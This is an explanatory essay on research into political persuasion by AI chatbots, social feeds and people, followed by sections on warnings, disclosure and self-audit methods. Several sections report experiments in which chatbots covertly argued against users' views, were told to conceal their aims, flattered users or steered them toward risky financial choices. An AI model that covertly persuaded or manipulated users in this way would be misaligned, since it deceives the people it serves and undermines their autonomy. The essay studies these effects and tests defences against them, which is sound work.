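Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims is more persuasive partly because the listener is more likely to hear the one that appeals to her most. This may explain why personalisation adds so little, since an AI that can offer 37 claims doesn't need to know in advance which of them will work on Anna.

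The AI also persuaded people to act. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

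Shorter studies found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect was left after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration with 5,198 people, in which a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 points on the study's scale to 0.206 after five weeks, leaving 57%. The chatbot was no more persuasive than a video of a human advocate, either immediately or later.

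So a single conversation in February could still have a substantial effect on Anna in April, but it would probably have little effect by the end of the year. If she still rated rent caps at 35 then, something else would probably be sustaining her opinion, such as good evidence, new conversations or the accounts she follows.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these conversations, participants had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. Hidden influence would more likely reach people while they were using a chatbot for something else. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. Kalla randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

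- a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade the user

The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a scale with an SD of 25 points, these shifts would be about 1 point and 9 points. On a question with two possible answers, the hidden persuasion changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

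One likely reason is that the topic seldom came up. People mostly ask chatbots about their own concerns, and someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet gives the chatbot no natural opening to discuss economic policy. The average of 0.034 SD includes everyone in the group, whether or not they ever raised the topic. If only one user in ten did, and the others were unaffected, the effect on those who did would be:

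0.034 ÷ 0.10 = 0.34 SD

That would be almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. But if nearly everyone raised the topic, the hidden arguments themselves must have been weak. The average alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but they have very different implications for Anna, who asked her chatbot about rent control directly.

Attention probably mattered too. In the open conversation, people had to think about the policy and respond to arguments, whereas a remark within an answer to another question is easy to skip. The open conversation also came last, so its effect may have had less time to fade before the final survey.

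Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the threat that AI persuasion poses to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for people who never discuss politics with chatbots but weaker for those who choose to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and that politics is among the subjects they discuss.

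The experiment also covered only one policy. Suppose a chatbot could shift the answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions by 1 percentage point each, and did this by changing the minds of 1% of its users on each question. The chance that it would change at least one of a given user's opinions would then be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

She would have little reason to suspect any particular opinion, but there would be a 40% chance that the chatbot had changed at least one of them. Nobody has tested whether hidden persuasion works on so many topics at once, or what effect it has over years of use.

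The chatbot in Kalla's experiment also argued against what people already thought. People might resist less if a chatbot pushed them further in the direction they already leaned, just as X's algorithm seems to have moved Republicans and independents more than Democrats. The experiment also didn't test people who seek out a chatbot's opinion and want to adopt it.

### Getting people to listen

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitude change when exposure is enforced. Political campaigns can't enforce it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that tried using AI to exchange text messages with voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign's report that only 1.7% of the voters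 it contacted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is about two or three voters in every thousand. Even if the AI moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average shift among all the voters contacted would be:

0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion had no visible effect on the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans paid for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and seeing an AI-generated advertisement is different from talking with a chatbot. Traditional advertisements have small effects. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters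 3.9 points toward her, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

Low reply rates limit what a campaign can achieve, but they are less reassuring to someone who did reply. Anna knows she had the conversation, so the figures for people who took part are more relevant to her own beliefs than the average over everyone the campaign contacted.

### Anna's 35 points

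If each of Anna's sources had an average effect, her feed might account for about 3 points of her change, an openly persuasive chatbot for 9 to 13, and her friend for 5 to 8, for a total of 17 to 24 points. The remaining 11 to 18 points could be random variation in how she answers, since two of her ratings might easily differ by 14 points without any change of opinion. One of her sources may also have affected her much more than average.

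These figures fit Anna's case only loosely. The experiments on X compared two kinds of feed, so they don't measure any effect the feeds had in common. Those feeds also spread their influence across many political topics, while Anna's concentrated it on one. Her chatbot may not have been trying to persuade her. The human persuaders were strangers, and a friend may be more persuasive. The effects may also overlap, because someone who has already heard from a friend that landlords will sell learns less when a chatbot repeats it.

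Even so, Anna should probably start by rereading what the chatbot wrote and checking what her friend told her, since long exchanges of arguments have changed people's views more than changes to their feeds have. She should then check whether a post in her feed first prompted her to ask the chatbot about rent control. If it did, much of the feed's effect may have come through a conversation she chose to start.

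## Do warnings protect people from influence?

If Anna can't count on noticing an influence herself, someone else could warn her about it. A chatbot could carry a label, for example, or a writing assistant could come with a notice that it favours one side. Researchers tested several such warnings in 2026, with conflicting results. One group found that telling people about an AI's bias did not protect them, while two others found that a few sentences of warning cut an AI's influence by about half.

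### How a warning could work

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed what is now the usual explanation of how people resist persuasion. People gradually learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. When people recognise a tactic, they reinterpret the message. A shop assistant's compliment, for example, starts to look like a sales tactic.

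If the model is right, a warning should help mainly when it tells people something new about the persuader's aims or methods. Warned people should argue back more. They should also judge the persuader differently, because Friestad and Wright expected people to use a sales attempt to assess the marketer as well as the product. But the model doesn't imply that warned people will always believe less. Someone who recognises a sales pitch may check its claims and decide they are true.

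Forewarning only tells people that a persuasion attempt is coming. Inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961, also gives them practice in resisting one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes McGuire's analogy with vaccines, in which people exposed to a weakened argument build defences against stronger ones. Researchers have since used inoculation against misinformation, for example in 90-second videos that showed about 5.4 million YouTube users examples of techniques such as scapegoating. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a 2010 analysis of many experiments, in which inoculation and forewarning increased resistance to persuasion by roughly 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations.

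### Biased autocomplete

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,582 participants, on AI writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group wrote with suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had programmed to favour testing. Each suggestion was about 24 words long, and participants could accept it by pressing the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the assistant.

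On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. That is roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as a conversation with a persuasive chatbot shifts people. The fixed list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes shifted too. This finding is less certain, because these people chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the control group from the start. They had still seen the suggestions and could have expressed the same ideas in their own words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that such assistants draw writers' attention to the suggestions, and that people who personalise a suggestion put the AI's framing into their own tone and reasoning.

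The second experiment tested warnings. Its 1,097 participants gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, favoured the conservative or the liberal side, depending on the topic. As in the first experiment, people who used it moved toward its position, while the control group didn't move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

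Most participants who had AI help didn't notice a problem. About three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A small earlier study, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022), found that people writing film reviews mostly missed the assistant's bias when it matched their own opinion. One assumed the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad.

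The basic effect of biased autocomplete is unlikely to be a fluke. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already reported it among 1,506 people who wrote about whether social media is good for society.

### Warnings before a conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with warnings about chatbots. They asked 3,208 Americans to discuss politics with a language model instructed to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

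In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. They rated their support for denser housing and zoning reform, and chose which of two non-profits should receive $100. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also learned which side it would argue for. Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of about 37% to 60%.

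The true figure is less certain than that range suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced the shift by only 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average. The two methods can give different results because some topics produced much larger shifts than others, and each method weights the topics differently.

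Another problem could make the warnings look weaker than they were. The model usually argued against a participant's starting view, so some of the 8.4 points probably came from extreme answers becoming milder, as in the spanking experiments, and no warning could have prevented that.

### Disclosing the machine or its purpose

The European Union's AI Act relies on a simpler kind of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of chatbots to make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested this approach in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the 1,500-person experiment mentioned earlier. Each participant had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 British policies. The three groups were:

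- people who saw no disclosure
- people who saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated
- people who saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal

The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points when they saw no disclosure, 13.1 when they saw only the label, and 6.3 when they also saw its instructions.

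The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said they had talked to one, and almost 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. A label might do more for posts in a feed, where readers often can't tell who or what wrote them.

The full-disclosure results fit the persuasion knowledge model well. People who read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, reported more counterarguing and found the conversation more manipulative, though they were not clearly angrier. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

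The researchers had told everyone that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. So people who knew that the chatbot's sponsor had taken a side still moved by about 13 points. The instructions revealed much more, including that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, but we can't tell from the experiment which part of the disclosure made the difference.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain any use of personal data to target people. The rules don't apply to chatbots. Extending them would help only if someone could check what campaigns disclosed, since a campaign that wanted to mislead voters could also lie about the instructions it gave its chatbot.

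### Why the results differ

The experiments differed both in what people were doing and in what the warning told them.

| Experiment | What people did | What they learned | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote an essay with an AI assistant | The assistant was biased | No reduction |
| Orchinik and Rand | Discussed politics with a chatbot | People can prompt chatbots to persuade | Cut by about half |
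| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label only | Discussed a policy with a chatbot | It was an AI | No reduction |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full disclosure | Discussed a policy with a chatbot | Its purpose and instructions | Cut by about half |

Warnings may have failed against autocomplete because the writers were producing the arguments themselves. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their attitudes to match what they had written, or infer their attitudes from it. The assistant's arguments might also have come to mind more easily afterwards. Similarly, in the choice blindness experiments, people who explained false survey answers moved further toward them than people who only read them out. A warning gives a writer a reason to distrust the assistant, but she may not extend that distrust to an essay she thinks of as her own.

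This could also explain why telling people about the bias afterwards didn't help. But the debriefing may have failed simply because it gave people no arguments for the other side. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, belief fell sharply after a debriefing in which a second AI went through the false claims one by one.

People in a conversation can also question each claim as it arrives, while an essay writer has nobody to argue with and a text to finish. Being in a conversation isn't enough to protect people, since readers in the e-book experiment knew that the chatbot would promote some books and the warning had no clear effect on their choices. But they had come for help choosing a book, not to argue. The evidence that counterarguing protects people is only suggestive, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about it after measuring attitudes, and people whose attitudes had changed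 less may have reported more counterarguing for that reason.

The wording of the warnings may matter too. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of Williams-Ceci's co-authors, says they told people that the AI would be biased "and nothing helped". Science News compares the warning to the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If it was that general, people may have learned little from it. A warning that an AI might be biased also leaves open whether anyone is trying to change the reader's mind.

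However, a warning doesn't seem to need a precise statement of intent. Orchinik and Rand found that their general warning worked about as well as the one naming the side the model would take, though the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points. The general warning did mention persuasion, so it gave people more information than a notice about mistakes.

Whether a warning works therefore probably depends more on what people are doing when they are exposed to the influence than on the warning's exact wording. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same warning to people who write with a biased assistant and to people who discuss the same topic with a biased chatbot.

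### Warnings during a conversation

Timing could also explain some of the failures. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning alongside the biased suggestions rather than before or after them. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested this with 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The chatbot sometimes flattered them, favoured particular brands or used other manipulative tactics. Some participants learned about these tactics in advance. A separate program, shown as an animated dog, warned others whenever it detected a manipulative tactic.

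Without any warning, people followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings during the conversation lowered this to 53.7%, while learning about the tactics in advance had no clear effect. Requiring people to write a response to each warning had no detectable extra benefit. The groups averaged only 30 people each, so the study could have missed moderate effects.

The people who resisted more were no better at recognising manipulation. Across the study, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings during the conversation didn't report greater awareness afterwards. A warning may make people more cautious about a recommendation without helping them explain what is wrong with it.

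*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that gave people much more information. In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. About half used the interface, which showed a notice after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface also tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the incentive behind it.

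People without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with it. A real tool would probably do less well, because this one took its labels from the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which a real manipulator would be unlikely to share. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels showed almost no agreement with theirs.

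Even when they could see the tags, people challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than one message in 20. They disputed its claims or reasoning in 28% of messages, and those who did so more often tended to move less toward its position. Challenging its motives was not reliably linked to the direction in which people moved. These are correlations, and people who were already hard to persuade may have argued more.

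The interface also lowered people's ratings of how ethical the chatbot was more than their intention to follow its advice (0.85 SD versus 0.52 SD lower than in the other group). Wei and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research, in which disclosure changed how people evaluated AI-generated content more readily than what they selected or shared.

### More discerning or just harder to move?

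A smaller change of opinion doesn't show that a warned person is judging claims better. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims to Anna, of which 12 are true and 8 are false. Without a warning, she believes 9 of the true claims and 6 of the false ones, or 15 in all. A warning could then affect her in very different ways:

| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 9 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 15 |
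| Warning makes her suspicious of everything | 6 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 10 |
| Warning makes her more discerning | 9 of 12 | 1 of 8 | 10 |

If each claim moved her opinion by the same amount, the two warnings would look equally effective in an experiment that measured only her opinion. The political experiments can't separate these effects, and neither can the DISARM experiment, because it included no chatbot that gave honest advice.

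People could reasonably give somewhat less weight to everything said by a chatbot instructed to support a policy, because it selects facts that favor the policy, much as Anna's feed selected studies on repairs.

A more informative test uses an AI that argues for the truth. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a language model argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Under the usual procedure, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, a difference that chance could explain. Presenting the conversation as a debate didn't detectably weaken the effect either. But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

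Only 132 people heard the announcement, so the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points. Costello and colleagues estimate a probability of at least 97% that the AI kept half or more of its effect, but the announcement could easily have reduced the effect by a quarter.

This suggests that people can know an AI wants to change their minds and still respond to good evidence. It doesn't show that warnings weaken bad arguments more than good ones, because the conspiracy and political experiments differed in other ways. Evidence can refute a conspiracy theory, whereas many political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides. The announcement also didn't mention concealment. To test discernment properly, researchers would need to give everyone the same warning and the same subject, then have some people talk with an honest chatbot and others with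 a dishonest one.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured discernment directly in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, using written claims rather than conversations. They randomly assigned 749 Americans to different briefings or none. The fullest briefing taught people to recognise strategies common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable they found 7 true and 13 false claims on a scale from 1 to 7.

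People in every group gave the true claims an average rating of about 5.1, so the training didn't make them cynical. But the training widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by only 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gap widened by 0.42 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.80.

Earlier research on inoculation is also divided. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an analysis of 33 experiments in which inoculation improved discernment without making people generally distrustful. Guo and colleagues cite a reanalysis which found that inoculation games made people more sceptical but did not improve their discernment.

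Suppose Anna's chatbot had instructions to argue against rent caps, and she had read them first. If that warning had cut her shift against the cap from 12.6 points to 6.3, she would now be about six points more favourable to it. That would be an improvement if the chatbot had misled her. But if it had fairly described the academic research on housing supply, the warning would have made her less responsive to good evidence.

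## Which methods of checking one's own beliefs work?

A warning has to reach people before or while they are influenced, so it would come too late for the opinion Anna already holds. She can still do a self-audit, meaning any deliberate check of where a belief came from and whether it is worth keeping. To learn where her opinion came from, Anna can keep dated records, change what she reads and watches, or trace claims to their sources. To test whether it is worth keeping, she can consider the opposite, explain how a rent cap would work, or swap the political labels. She can also ask someone else to audit the belief, which may help with both questions.

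### Dated records

Anna writes down the date, her rating of the rent cap, how confident she is, her main reasons, and what evidence would change her mind. A few weeks later she rates the cap again without looking at the old entry, then compares the two. The written record is more reliable than her memory, because people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

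To interpret the comparison, she needs to know how much her ratings vary for no particular reason. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, asked Americans to rate a policy on a seven-point scale and then had some of them watch an unrelated seven-minute video. Afterwards, 17.4% of these viewers gave a different rating, and 6.4% had moved between supporting the policy, opposing it and being neutral. The video gave them no reason to change, though some may still have been thinking about the introduction to the policy they had read just before it.

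Anna should therefore compare several entries rather than two. If her ratings vary at random with an SD of 10 points, as assumed earlier, the average of four ratings has an SD of only 10 ÷ √4 = 5. The difference between two such averages then has an SD of:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

A 15-point change between the averages would be hard to explain by chance, although the same change between two single ratings would be ordinary.

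Dates can also rule out some causes. Suppose Anna's diary shows 66 on 7 February and 48 on 21 February, and she first asked the chatbot about rent control on 25 February. The chatbot can't have caused that drop. But she was talking to her friend and scrolling through her feed during that fortnight, so she can't tell from the diary which of them caused it. If the argument about landlords selling doesn't appear in her written reasons until March, she may have adopted it to justify a change that had already begun, unless she had heard it earlier and not written it down.

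Keeping records also has a risk, because people who explained false survey answers shifted their views further toward those answers. Anna should therefore keep her reasons short and include some against her view. If she never kept a diary, her old messages and the saved chatbot conversation can partly replace one.

### Changing what one sees

Anna could also leave her feed for a few weeks, or add a source from the other side, and see whether her opinion changes. Researchers have run large experiments of both kinds.

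In the largest deactivation experiment, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid about a quarter of the users $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US election. They paid the rest $25 to deactivate for one week, so that both groups experienced leaving. The longer break had effects close to zero on people's positions on political issues, their hostility to the other party and their opinions of the candidates. It may have slightly reduced support for Donald Trump, but this result did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

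*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and summarises two earlier ones.

| Experiment | Time off Facebook | News knowledge | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | A month | Fell | Fell between parties |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | About a week | Fell | Rose between ethnic groups |
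| United States, 2020 | Six weeks | No clear change overall | No clear change |
| France, 2022 | About three weeks | Fell | No clear change |

The Bosnian result may reflect the timing of the experiment, which took place around the day that commemorates the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook may have missed expressions of regret from other ethnic groups and talked mostly with members of their own. In France, only a little over a third of the people paid to leave said they had stopped checking their feed completely, so a stricter break might have had larger effects.

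Facebook may still have influenced people's politics despite these results. Gentzkow told SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, that the platforms could have contributed to polarisation in earlier years even if using them just before the election had little effect. The experiment on X's algorithm supports this possibility, since turning the algorithm on moved opinions but turning it off did not move them back.

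Adding an opposing source had clearer effects. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited regular Fox News viewers who, according to Columbia Journalism Review, reported watching about 14 hours of the channel a week. As Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* describes, the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020, while another 459 kept their usual habits. The CNN group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. Compared with the others, they were:

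- 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the US
- 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding
- 7 points more likely to support voting by mail

In *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), Fox viewers who steadily watched opposing news came to think worse of Trump and became more aware of bias at Fox, but they didn't change which party they identified with. Broockman and Kalla conclude that steady exposure to opposing news can teach people things and moderate their views, though many researchers would have expected it to harden those views. Most of the viewers later went back to Fox, and many of the effects seem to have faded.

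Payment probably mattered, because the researchers also quizzed viewers on what they had watched. People whose news habits change more gently may change their opinions less. *The consequences of online partisan media* reports that a 2018 experiment shifting people's online news toward left-leaning or right-leaning sites had little direct effect on their opinions, but that both groups trusted mainstream media less for up to a year. So someone who changes her news sources to test her beliefs may pick up new attitudes by doing so.

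The experiments compared hundreds or thousands of people. Anna has only herself, and rent control will be in the news whatever she reads. She could alternate between weeks with the feed and weeks without it, rating the cap each week. With an SD of 10 points per rating, and *n* ratings of each kind, the difference between her two averages would have an SD of √(200 ÷ *n*). For a 3-point effect, roughly what switching feeds might produce, to be twice that size:

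√(200 ÷ *n*) = 1.5, so *n* ≈ 89

Anna would need 89 weeks on the feed and 89 weeks off it, nearly three and a half years in total. To detect a 10-point effect, she would need only 8 weeks of each. Both estimates assume that the feed's influence disappears as soon as she stops using it. She can therefore detect a large influence this way, but not an ordinary one.

If she adds a source instead and her opinion changes a lot, she has learned that it depended on what she was reading. But she won't know which selection of evidence was fairer. CNN leaves things out too, and a tenants' campaign is no more likely than a landlords' association to give her all the evidence.

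### Tracing claims and finding what is missing

In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla call the pattern they found "partisan coverage filtering", in which networks choose what to report according to whether it helps their side. During the experiment, CNN focused on COVID and election integrity, while Fox focused on race and protests. A Fox viewer who checked every story she saw might have caught some errors, but she would have missed the stories Fox didn't run.

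Tracing claims therefore has two parts. Anna first lists the claims her opinion depends on, finds the original source of each, and checks whether it supports the claim. This is how she would discover that her friend misremembered a figure. She then looks for relevant evidence that none of her sources mentioned. For this she needs a list of evidence that her sources didn't choose, such as a review of all the research on rent control or the references in the best report from the other side. In the earlier example about repairs, a review could lead her to the twelve studies her feed left out.

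Just reminding people to check seems to do little. In the French experiment, a randomly chosen half of the people who left Facebook also received four messages, one of which warned them about misinformation and advised them to cross-check what they read. Arceneaux and colleagues found little evidence that the messages made them better informed. But the messages were only brief advice, which people can agree with but not follow. In *Factual Knowledge can reduce Attitude Polarization* (Stagnaro, 2025), people instead had an incentive to learn facts about gun control. As the title indicates, knowing more facts can bring opposing attitudes closer together.

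If tracing turns up a false claim or a gap in Anna's evidence, she learns that the evidence was worse than she thought. She doesn't learn how much the problem influenced her belief, since she may have barely noticed the false figure. But she can now weigh the correct figure and the missing studies. Records and changes to her feed don't give her comparable evidence, so tracing is the most useful of the three methods even for someone who doesn't care how her belief began.

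### Considering the opposite

A person can have all the evidence and still judge it unfairly. To check for this, Anna can ask whether she would have found each piece of evidence as convincing if it had supported the opposite view. She can then list the best reasons to think her opinion is wrong.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several common biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. They asked some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both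 experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than being asked to be fair.

Given the bias blind spot, it makes sense that telling people to imagine a different result would work better than telling them to be fair. Someone who believes she is already being fair can't do much with an instruction to be fair, but she can still imagine a different result.

Considering the opposite also works on numerical estimates. An anchor is a figure that draws people's estimates toward it, even when it is a poor guide. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less influenced by it. In a second study, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite added together, which suggests that the exercise counteracts the anchor's influence without removing it.

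Suppose Anna was impressed by a study of 200 flats that found landlords neglecting repairs under a rent cap. She can check for a double standard by asking whether she would have called the same study too small to matter if it had found no neglect. If so, she should give the study less weight, though how much less is a matter of judgment. Passing this test shows only that she treats the evidence she has evenly, and she may still be missing other evidence.

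A vaguer version of the exercise may not help. Li and colleagues asked one group to write for seven minutes about their view of a policy, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. Their positions ended up slightly more extreme, by 0.14 SD, than those of people who had watched the unrelated video. The researchers made many comparisons, so this difference could be a fluke. But writing out one's own view first may strengthen it more than briefly thinking about opponents weakens it. Anna should do the exercise one piece of evidence at a time.

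### Explaining how the policy would work

People often think they understand a policy until they have to explain, step by step, how it would produce its effects. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After participants explained how two of the policies worked, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

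People's opinions also became more moderate after they explained a policy. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after, the average distance from the middle of the scale, which could range from 0 to 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, explaining a policy made people more moderate, but listing reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. In a third, people with strong views were less likely to donate a small bonus to a campaign group after explaining the policy than after listing reasons.

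Fernbach and colleagues thought explaining a policy works because it forces people to confront what they don't know, whereas people can give reasons for a position by appealing to a value or repeating what they have heard. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, published their plans in advance and repeated the experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it didn't make their positions more moderate.

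In the largest test, Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who explained their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions rather than more moderate ones. The issues were more controversial than in the original experiments, and the city had recently had a major political conflict, so the result may not apply to calmer debates. But the original experiments were small, and the moderating effect they found is not reliable.

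This is less of a failure for a self-audit than it sounds, because Anna is trying to find out whether she understands the policy she opposes, not to moderate her view. She might begin by explaining that a cap lowers landlords' income, so some of them sell, which leaves fewer flats to rent. Then she might notice that if a renting family buys one of those flats, there is one fewer flat to rent but also one fewer household looking for one. That would give her a specific question to look up, such as how many of the buyers had been renting.

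She can't learn the answer from the exercise, and she may keep her rating at 35 despite the gap. That could be reasonable if she was relying on economists' judgment, or on a principle about property, rather than on her own understanding of the housing market, but she should then stop giving the mechanism as her reason.

### Swapping the labels

Another test is to change who is said to support a proposal and see whether one's judgment of it changes. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen (not the philosopher G. A. Cohen discussed earlier) ran the classic experiments. In the first study in *Party Over Policy* (2003), students with strong political views read a news report about a welfare proposal. Some read about a plan more generous than any in the country, which gave a family with one child nearly $800 a month, plus housing subsidies and college tuition. Others read about an exceptionally harsh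 plan, with $250 a month and few other benefits. The report stated that either Democrats or Republicans overwhelmingly supported the plan.

The party's position determined the students' opinions almost completely. On a seven-point scale, liberals rated plans an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported them and 3.15 when Democrats opposed them, regardless of how generous the plans were. Conservatives gave averages of 5.49 to plans that Republicans supported and 2.69 to plans that Republicans opposed. A second group of liberals, who saw the plans without party labels, preferred the generous one. Students who knew more about welfare followed their party just as closely.

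In a later study, students who saw party labels reported reading about the policy as carefully as those who didn't, and remembered as much of it. But the labels affected what they thought the policy was. Liberals who learned that Democrats opposed a job-training programme were more likely to imagine it offering menial work, while liberals who saw no label thought of good wages and useful skills.

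Students denied that their party had influenced them. In the first study, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 as a cause of their opinion, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. The main studies had only about 30 to 80 students each, and participants had only a news report to go on. But something similar happens with real policies. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found that Finnish voters' preferences shifted after parties they supported introduced welfare reforms.

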